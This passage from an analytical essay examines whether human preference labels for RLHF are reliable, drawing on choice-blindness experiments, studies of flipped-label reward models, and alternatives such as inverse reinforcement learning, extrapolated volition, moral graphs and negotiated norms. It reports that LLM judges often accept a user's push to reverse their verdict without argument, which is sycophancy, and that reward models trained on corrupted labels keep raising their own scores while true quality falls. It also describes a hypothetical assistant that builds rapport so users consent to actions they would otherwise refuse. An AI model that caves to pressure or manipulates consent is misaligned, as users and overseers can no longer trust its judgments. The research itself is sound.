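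The answers may have made swaps hard to spot. They were at most 500 characters long, and Wu required only about a tenth of the text to differ between the two answers in a pair. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar answers than another popular dataset does. Participants also had nothing to gain or lose from the choice, unlike someone who has to act on the advice. A low detection rate under these conditions is weak evidence of how firmly people hold views they care about. However, the conditions resemble ordinary annotation work, which also involves unfamiliar texts and low stakes.

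### What the annotators wrote about the wrong answer

Wu sorted the 200 explanations by comparing their content with both answers. For example, if someone praised a list of steps and only the swapped answer contained one, the explanation matched the swapped answer.

| What the explanation matched | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the person objected | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
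| The original answer | 69 (34.5%) | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped answer | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

AI raters sorted the explanations without knowing who had objected, and Wu reports that all their classifications were checked by hand. A second group of raters then re-examined the explanations that seemed to match the swapped answer and reclassified 13 cases. Sorting explanations takes more judgment than spotting an objection, especially when the two answers overlap. Wu says the sorting would be more trustworthy if people independently checked a sample.

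The 42 explanations that matched the swapped answer are the best evidence of choice blindness in the study. The people who gave them praised something they had not chosen, as some participants did in the card trick.

The participants who wrote the 69 explanations that matched the original answer apparently still remembered what they had liked about it, and may have typed it without rereading the page. People in the moral survey had to read the reversed statement aloud, but Wu's participants did not have to read the swapped answer. In Wu's first coding, every explanation without an objection counted as confabulation, but someone who praises the answer they really chose may be giving their real reason.

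The vague explanations are hard to interpret. A person who writes "I like it" may have had no reason for the choice, or may have wanted to finish quickly. Participants also explained six choices that Wu had not swapped. If they were just as vague about those, the swap would not explain their vagueness.

### AI judges told that they had chosen the other answer

Many developers now use a language model as a *judge* that compares answers in place of an annotator. Wu tested fifteen of these models on 200 pairs from the same dataset. After each model chose an answer and gave its reasoning, Wu sent a message thanking it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the switch in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 34%.

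The models appeared to do much better than the annotators, but they had the advantage that their first response was still in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four models, in the worst case from almost never to more than half of trials. Wu concludes that the models had detected the false statement by comparing it with their earlier text, not by monitoring their own preferences.

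The comparison between models and people is loose, because a model has little to consult besides the text of its conversation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten options. When nothing in the conversation recorded a choice, the model's later answers were spread across the ten. When the researchers wrote a particular choice into the conversation, the model gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and its explanations matched whichever choice was written there. Deleting a model's reasoning therefore removes much of the only evidence it has about its choice, whereas a person handed the wrong photograph may still remember the right one.

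Models treat an answer differently when they are told it is their own. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), they tend to keep an earlier answer if they can see it and it is labelled as theirs. When researchers told them it came from another model, this tendency disappeared, and they changed their answers about equally often whether the earlier one was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

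In Wu's final test, the user correctly named the model's choice, said that the other answer was much better, and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4%, although the user gave no argument. For two of the fifteen models, a programming error added a false statement about the choice.

These results matter most when a developer lets someone discuss a verdict with the judge before recording it. Recording the first verdict and ending the conversation avoids both problems. The exact rates may be out of date, since Wu's models included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026.

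### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In the third experiment, Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and flipped the labels on a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

Wu measured both *accuracy*, how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that annotators preferred, and the *reward margin*, how much higher that answer scores than the other on average. Flipping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and flipping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy hardly changed at first, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss most of the damage. For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and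 4.5 points with 30%.

A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of labels are then flipped. The labels for A will consist of the 70% of A's supporters whose labels survive and the 30% of B's supporters whose labels flip:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

So A still wins, but with 62% of the labels instead of 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead in score falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. The next table shows the results for other flip rates.

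| Labels flipped | Labels for A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 |

Accuracy depends only on whether A is ahead, which it is in every row but the last. The lead starts shrinking immediately and halves at a flip rate of about 22%. It would halve by 25% however evenly people were divided, so this calculation alone can't explain Gemma's 32.6%. Real models learn from a limited number of examples and don't reproduce the proportions in their labels exactly. That is also why accuracy declines a little before 50%, since chance can easily reverse a small lead.

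Shen and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024, with four datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy held up fairly well until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped, while the models' confidence in their preferred answers drifted towards 50%. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, which is some evidence against Wu's suggestion that larger models may tolerate more bad labels. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, for instance, it would have fallen to about 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

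A larger model held up better on other data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.3% on a standard test when trained on unaltered labels and 75.7% when half of its labels were random. About half of the random labels are right by chance, so randomizing half of the labels is similar to flipping a quarter of them.

Wu also used a method called *best-of-N* to check whether flipped labels lead to worse answers. A language model writes several answers to one request, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a separate reward model, used as the standard, scores that pick. Picks based on unaltered labels scored 0.335 higher than answers chosen at random. With half of the labels flipped, this advantage disappeared, even though the faulty reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising.

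The rising scores are no surprise, because the highest of ten numbers is usually greater than the highest of two, even if all are random. A developer who looked only at those scores would still think training was going well. Failure was also certain with half of the labels flipped, because such labels contain no information about what anyone prefers.

The shrinking margin is harder to judge. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model would pick the same answers if all its leads were halved. Smaller leads can matter in full RLHF, where developers usually subtract a penalty if the language model strays too far from where it started. A lead of 1.39 might outweigh a penalty that is too large for a lead of 0.49. If all leads shrink together, though, the developer can multiply the scores to compensate.

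### Errors that follow a pattern

Leads probably won't shrink together, because some labels are likely to be wrong more often than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 a.m. and one of the answers moves it to 2 p.m., so annotators will nearly always agree. In the second, one answer gives practical help and the other gives sympathy, and either could be better.

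Suppose that 80% of people prefer the correct appointment and 80% prefer practical help. If 5% of the appointment labels and 30% of the help labels are flipped, the correct appointment gets 77% of the labels and a lead of 1.21 in the reward model's scores, while practical help gets 62% and a lead of 0.49. The reward model would weight the correct time about two and a half times as heavily as practical help, though people's preferences were equally strong. Multiplying all the scores by the same number would not correct this, because the ratio would stay the same.

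Errors related to a visible feature can do even more damage. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers flipped 10% of HH-RLHF labels before training a model with DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Accuracy was 63.3% with no flips, 62.3% with random flips, and 51.7%, barely better than guessing, when the flips depended on the length of the answers.

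A bias that annotators share is closer to what the constructed-preference view predicts, because the layout or wording of a question would push many people in the same direction. Random errors matter less when there are many labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels were reversed by chance, yet the results followed the same trend as with noiseless labels. The researchers suspect, however, that the trend needs more comparisons to emerge clearly. Wu's main tests flipped labels at random, so they may underestimate the harm from a shared bias.

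Some of the damage in Wu's experiment did follow a pattern. DeBERTa already scored longer answers slightly higher when trained on the original labels, with a correlation of 0.16 between length and score. The correlation rose to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. As the labels became less informative, the model relied more on length, which is easy to detect.

### Whether a missed swap means a wrong label

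Wu's participants clicked on an answer before anyone swapped it, so a developer who recorded those clicks would have had all 200 real choices, including those of people who later praised the wrong answer. The third experiment found that reward models perform worse when a sixth to a third of labels are wrong, but the 91% of swaps that people missed in the first experiment does not show that the labels developers actually use contain that many errors.

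Wu chose the flip rates. They show what would happen to a reward model if a certain share of labels were wrong, but the annotator experiment doesn't measure the actual share. Whether or not people noticed the swaps, they could pick the same answer each time they compared a pair or choose differently the next day.

The missed swaps would matter more if a developer asked annotators to revisit their choices, as some projects do by asking for explanations and others might do by asking for confirmation. If a software error displayed the rejected answer as the chosen one, most annotators might miss the error, and about a fifth might give reasons that fit the rejected answer. A developer who trained a system on those reasons would teach it to value things the annotators had not chosen.

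HH-RLHF contained questionable labels before Wu flipped any. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic did not select its annotators by how well they agreed, and hoped that varied data would make up for less checking. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong.

That estimate seems low. If each pair had one right answer, and researchers and annotators made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean each group was wrong about 25% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63). *RLTHF* (2025) arrives at a similar figure. Its researchers flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that their model disagreed with, and a language model trained on the changed labels improved more than one trained on the originals. But both calculations count any disagreement as an error, and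 people may have disagreed because they wanted different things.

### How often people repeat their labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether annotators' choices are stable. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

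| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The lower figure is a little better than it looks. Participants could also say that the two answers were about the same, so some who failed to repeat a preference may have become undecided without switching sides. A person who picked at random from the five options would favour the same answer again only 40% of the time. Even so, these participants were judging answers to their own questions, which they presumably cared about more than Wu's participants cared about strangers' conversations. The researchers excluded the "slightly better" judgments when testing their reward model because they considered them too unreliable.

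We can use the overall figure to estimate how often a single label would be misleading. If we ignore the undecided, someone who picks their usual answer 80% of the time will agree with themselves in 68% of repeats (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A single label would then have a 20% chance of recording the answer the person usually rejects, compared with 14% for the hardest kidney decisions in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. But with only 75 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 57% to 78%.

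Wu flipped labels that came from real annotators, so the 0% point on Wu's curve already includes whatever inconsistency those annotators had. Looking up this 20% on the curve therefore doesn't show that DeBERTa's margin had already halved.

People are steadier in some other labelling tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated how similar two AI answers were gave stable ratings after a long delay, even with the answers in reverse order. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes one annotator who rescored the same images after six months, and whose new scores mostly differed from the old ones by a single step. These results suggest that part of the instability comes from preferences themselves and not just from careless work, although similarity is easier to check than quality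 and one annotator is not much evidence.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* is the largest analysis of repeated labels and makes the strongest claims. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material twice. In the PRISM dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100.

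The researchers sorted the 44 inconsistent cases with identical material by probable cause. They attributed 25 to *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no preference but respond because somebody asked. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

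However, the researchers chose between these two causes mainly by looking at the content. They assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they counted every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude. But participants in PRISM scored answers from several models together, and a greeting may seem worse beside a warmer one. The slider also started at the middle score of 50. The scores show that people were inconsistent, but the reason is much less certain.

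In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. When two requests had almost the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another version of it. This is good evidence that wording can change a rating. Technical language may have kept some people from realising how dangerous the second version was, in which case they misunderstood the request rather than lacked a view about reactors.

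Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of annotators rated requests as less harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests, so inconsistent answers may not cancel out when a developer pools them. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whatever they think about a particular request. The researchers say that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and they leave open whether removing the least consistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

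## Learning values from behaviour, idealised judgment or deliberation instead

Annotators contradict themselves, and most fail to correct a false record of their own choice. A developer who no longer trusts what annotators report might instead watch what people do, work out what they would want after careful thought, help them reach a considered view in conversation, or look for rules they can agree on. The findings about dumbfounding, confabulation and choice blindness matter for all four approaches, but more for some than others.

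### What behaviour leaves open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way of learning what people want by watching them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which scores what a system does, and finds the behaviour that scores highest. The inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Because people don't have to answer questions, they have no opportunity to confabulate.

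Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers tended to choose the stockings on the right, but said they chose for quality. A program that learned values from their choices, and assumed they chose well, would infer that people value stockings for being on the right. What the shoppers said about quality would be a better guide to what they wanted.

The program could avoid the mistake if it knew how people tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether it could learn that from behaviour too. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's reasoning and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, however absurd, some planner would produce that behaviour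 from that reward function.

Suppose we watch the man who condemned his neighbour for reading her daughter's diary. He leaves a letter addressed to his wife sealed, reads a note on a colleague's desk, and leaves his son's phone alone. The table gives three explanations of his behaviour and the score each of his options gets under them.

| Situation | What he does | He pursues his goals | He acts against his goals | He has no goals |
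|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife's letter | Leaves it | Leave 1, read 0 | Leave −1, read 0 | Leave 0, read 0 |
| Colleague's note | Reads it | Leave 0, read 1 | Leave 0, read −1 | Leave 0, read 0 |
| Son's phone | Leaves it | Leave 1, read 0 | Leave −1, read 0 | Leave 0, read 0 |
| How he chooses | | Takes the highest score | Takes the lowest score | Follows fixed habits, whatever the scores |

All three explanations fit his behaviour perfectly. Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because each explanation could also fit the new observations. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

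Which explanation is right matters as soon as someone wants to help him. Suppose an assistant is looking after his post and another letter arrives for his wife. Under the first explanation it should leave the letter sealed, under the second it should open the letter, and under the third it has no reason to do either. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with rival scientific theories. A scientist can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, but two accounts of a person's goals can make the same predictions and may still call for opposite actions from anyone who serves those goals.

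Nobody seriously thinks that the man fails at everything he wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule this out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it down. Reversing both the man's goals and his way of pursuing them adds very little code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

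The explanations in the table are probably simpler than the true one, because they add almost nothing to the list of what he did. A realistic account would be that he values privacy but was too curious about the note, and it would have to specify how curious he gets and when. The paper's example is *anchoring*. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people would have to include such details. This part of the argument is informal, and the paper labels it a conjecture. The argument about reversed goals is more secure, because it needs only a programming language in which reversing something is easy.

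Developers usually handle the problem by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors. In the most common version, *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability that someone chooses A over B is σ(β × (U(A) − U(B))). Here U is how much the person values an option, β is how reliably they act on their values, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, which sets β to 1. If A is worth 1 more than B and β is 2, the person will choose A 88% of the time. But if A is worth 1 less than B and β is −2, the minus signs cancel and the probability is again 88%. No data can distinguish these cases, so developers assume that β is positive.

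That decision is reasonable, but it accounts only for random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people also deviate systematically from their best choice. The formula would treat a consistent tendency to choose the right-hand stockings as a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a belief an observer brings to the data about which goals are likely or what counts as choosing sensibly. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, often the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because a few of these assumptions might allow an AI system to infer the rest.

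Stated values could supply one. If the man says he believes in privacy and apologises to his colleague, we would treat the note as a lapse and the letter and the phone as better evidence of what he wants. His words are behaviour too, and a man who always acted against his goals might misstate them. So we have to assume that people usually try to say what they want and are right more often than not. This is a much weaker assumption than that they know what caused each choice, which the experiments on confabulation put in doubt. Most of the people Morris and colleagues tested could say fairly accurately which features of a home they cared about.

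Armstrong and Mindermann are less confident about asking people what they value. They point out that people assess their own values differently when the same questions come in a different order. In another experiment, researchers argued with people about the rational way to choose between gambles, and some changed their minds. Behaviour has a similar weakness, since putting expensive wine at eye level in a shop can affect sales just as a leading question can affect answers. An AI system could also influence the behaviour it learns from. In the paper's example, a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the sales that they like the products.

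We could also look at how someone reaches a choice. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. Bob has been playing as though he has them, but Alice stays in. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, which she expects to do because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. To see this in a human brain, we would first have to know which activity represents the cards. Until we know that, it is easier to watch Alice play other hands or to ask her, but both require assumptions about how to interpret what she does or says.

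Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, reaches the harsher conclusion that more data on people's choices can't resolve what those choices express. Someone who prefers one AI answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, following a whim, conforming or misunderstanding the options, and the recorded choice is the same in every case. The conclusion seems too strong for some of these causes, since a whim will often have passed by next week and a misunderstanding may disappear when somebody explains the options. But data can't establish that an AI system *should* respect the lasting, informed choice. Someone has to decide to give more weight to what people want under better conditions.

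### What a person would want on reflection

The best-known way to improve one's moral views by reflection is *reflective equilibrium*, which the philosopher John Rawls named in 1971. A person compares her principles with her verdicts on particular cases, and revises whichever she trusts less until they fit together.

The man in the diary example might start from the principle that everyone is entitled to privacy. He thinks of a girl who has talked about suicide, and finds he would want her mother to read the diary. He trusts this judgment more than the principle, so he adds an exception for serious danger. He then has to decide whether smoking is a serious danger. Two of the four students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed about Julie and Mark made a similar revision.

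This kind of reflection can expose a bad reason. If the man still condemns reading the diary when he imagines that the girl never finds out, damaged trust can't be his whole reason. But reflection will not expose a false reason that fits all of someone's verdicts, and people can use it to adjust a rationalization until it does fit. The landlord who turns away foreigners but believes he cares only about quiet might go through his past decisions and refine what he means by "quiet", adding a rule about large families and another about late shifts, until his principle excludes everyone he turned away and nobody he accepted.

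In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI system should reflect on people's behalf. In one example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better. The AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree.

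Three measures are meant to constrain the prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept at once that he wants the other box, so the distance in his case is short. The system should need much stronger agreement to do something for people than to prevent something, and it should stop if people's wishes prove too chaotic to predict. Yudkowsky doesn't think people should treat each other this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, one should normally accept the friend's answer, because humans are too unreliable at such predictions and too fond of interfering.

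In one of Yudkowsky's examples of rationalization, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but makes up the justification that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI system examines his mind and finds that this hope would grow stronger over the years, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition.

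So reflection corrects the rationalization here, but this requires the system to detect the real cause of Fred's plan, which no present method could reliably do. The correction also depends on another of Fred's values, his belief about hatred, and on the kind of person he hopes to become. If Fred were instead ashamed of his pity and hoped to become hard enough to deal with people like Steve, making him more like the person he wished to be would weaken the pity, and the plan might survive. Yudkowsky includes growing up together partly because contact with other people can make us nicer, but nothing guarantees that it will. Spizzirri objects more generally to settling conflicts between values by asking how people would like to settle them, because those wishes are also values and can conflict just as badly.

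*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues against treating an idealised self as the final authority. Carlsmith, who later helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, holds that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often here and now. He accepts that someone can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, as Fred was about the boxes. But there are many ways to idealise a person. Ten years of reflecting alone might leave Fred with different values than ten years of arguing with friends, and his present self would have to decide how much authority to give each of these future selves.

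If that is right, whether reflection removes rationalizations depends on how people reflect and where they start. The false records that Strandberg and colleagues gave people still influenced their opinions a week later, so someone who began to reflect just after receiving one would start from an opinion that the experimenter had partly shaped.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines another way to correct values, which is to ask where they came from. If you discovered that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, you would no longer have any grounds for the belief, though it could still be true by coincidence. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection influenced our values in a similar way, because it favoured those that helped our ancestors reproduce,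 whether or not they were morally correct.

Some of these arguments are *local*, targeting particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of favouring our own species, and leaving us other values to correct them with. *Global* arguments target all moral values. If a global argument succeeded, reflection would be useless, because every value we might use to correct another would have the same defect. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible kind, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs because of it. They add that debunking may have less force if moral facts depend on our attitudes. Table manners, for example, aren't debunked by the fact that we could have had different ones.

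When psychologists show someone what caused their verdict, they discredit one ground for it and leave the others standing, as a local argument does. The landlord needs this information most, because reflection alone left his prejudice intact. If an analysis of his decisions showed that nationality mattered a great deal and noise hardly at all, he could still defend them, but he would have to defend deciding largely by nationality.

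### From an interview to a moral graph

Deliberation leaves the reflecting to the people themselves. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, describes a way to collect values through interviews and combine them in a *moral graph*. This is a map in which an arrow leads from one value to another if people consider the second wiser in a particular kind of situation. The process has four steps:

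1. The participant picks one of three requests to ChatGPT and says what it should consider in replying. The requests come from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews the participant. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about a real choice they have made and what they paid attention to.
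3. The chatbot writes a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. For someone choosing a restaurant in which to meet an old friend, the list might include intimacy but not whether the place is open, which matters only as a means.
4. The participant reads three stories by GPT-4, each about someone who moves from one value to another, and says whether that person became wiser. If most people say yes, an arrow joins the two values.

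One card for the parent, "Inspiring Discipline", recommended role models and strategies for instilling discipline. Another, "Igniting Curiosity", included an instruction for ChatGPT to look for moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom when the problem was motivation, since both values aim at a sense of achievement.

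Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed a circle in only one small place. When participants saw their own value beside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, 89% said its position was fair. About as many felt the process had represented them well.

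The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A value gains more when people judge it wiser than another highly ranked value. The researchers hoped this would move values that reflect expertise up the ranking. In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had or considered an abortion, and the most common value card from these conversations was "Informed Autonomy". It climbed the ranking as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is only one value on one topic.

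### Whether an approved card states a person's value

Wu's annotators seemed satisfied too, since they let nearly all the swapped answers pass. The comparison is harsh on the moral graph study, because the annotators were judging unfamiliar texts, whereas a values card describes something the participant has just talked about. Participants in that study also had an explicit chance to reject or edit their card. But this may protect them less than it seems, since people in the online survey in Argentina had a similar chance and still accepted most of the altered answers.

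The moral graph study included something like a swap. To avoid collecting duplicate values, the software looked for an existing card with the same meaning before showing participants the one it had written for them. If it found a match, it showed them that card instead and asked how well it represented what they cared about. When the researchers checked afterwards, 95% felt well represented by the shared card.

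The software may have matched the cards well, since it counted two cards as the same only if they would lead someone to pay attention to exactly the same things. But nobody was deliberately given a wrong card, so we can't tell how much of the 95% came from good matching and how much from a willingness to agree. A future study could give some participants a card that leaves out their main concern, or recommends the opposite, and count how many object.

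At least one participant did object. She opposed abortion on religious grounds, and under her card, ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved of this for Christians but said that encouraging anyone to follow another religion would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card was only about her own values and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no, and when it asked again, she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value without showing her a card that included this condition, so the process recorded a broader value than the one she had stated, even though she had explained her objection.

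The interview asks people what they paid attention to in past choices, and Nisbett and Wilson found that people can answer such questions fluently but wrongly. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that it is hard to fake a card, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what it leads them to notice. That may stop people from borrowing a politician's slogan, but they could still be sincerely mistaken. Guided interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that a good interviewer may help people to know their reasons better, though nobody has tested whether this chatbot does.

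The stories are a more obvious source of bias. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that the change of values would look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and that they don't know by how much. A useful test would be to show other participants an equally convincing story in which someone starts with curiosity and learns the importance of discipline. If most of them also thought that this person had become wiser, the direction of the arrow between the two values would depend on which story participants read.

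Approval still matters, because a person who reads a card, corrects it and accepts it has made a commitment of the kind McGeer describes, even if the interview helped to form that commitment. Researchers could test whether she held the value before the interview by comparing her card with her verdicts on new cases, or by asking her a week later to pick the card out from several similar ones.

### Norms that the people affected could accept

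A developer might not need to know what each person privately values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, because people construct preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and between contexts. They propose that a system should instead follow norms that suit its role, much as we expect certain conduct from a doctor whatever a particular patient prefers. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. On their view, everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its norms, which would differ between systems. They offer this as a research programme, not a finished method.

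A group of parents, teenagers, teachers and doctors might agree that the assistant for parents should not help a parent read a child's private writing unless there is reason to fear serious harm, and that even then it should first suggest talking to the child. The man who disliked his neighbour could accept this rule, and so could the neighbour. The group can judge the argument about trust on its merits, so the developer would not have to find out what really caused the man's verdict, and most of the evidence about confabulation would no longer be a strong objection.

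Norms could also improve annotation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers confuse people's judgments about a particular norm with their overall preferences. A developer could ask annotators the narrower question of whether either answer breaks the rule about private writing, instead of which answer is better. An answer's length or tone should then influence them less, although they could still make mistakes.

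But people may accept a norm because of a rationalization. Suppose that landlords and tenants are negotiating rules for an AI system that selects tenants. The landlord who turns away foreigners proposes that it should favour quiet households, and he sincerely believes that noise is his concern. His motive matters after all, because it led him to propose a rule that will also turn away foreigners. The best protection is that the tenants must agree too. They have good reason to notice whom the rule would exclude, and Haidt's model suggests that they are more likely than the landlord to change his mind.

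This protection fails when all the participants share the rationalization, or when those who suffer from it are absent. If our habit of favouring our own species is as unjustified as some debunking arguments claim, a negotiation among humans is unlikely to correct it, because no animal can object. Participants may also agree to something only because of its wording or what they discussed first. An AI system could have the same effect. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that builds emotional rapport with its users, who then explicitly consent to actions they would otherwise have refused.

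Asking which norms people *could* reasonably accept would avoid relying on actual agreement, but somebody would then have to judge what is reasonable, which brings back the difficulties of idealised values. Agreeing on a rule also doesn't settle every case. Spizzirri remarks of the instruction to be helpful and harmless that a rule can state a conflict between two values without resolving it. Under the rule about diaries, someone still has to decide how much danger is serious.

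One practical advantage norms do have over a reward model's scores is that people can read them. If the rule about quiet households turns out to exclude mostly foreign families, a tenants' group can point to the wording, show whom the system has rejected, and ask the landlords to defend the rule again.
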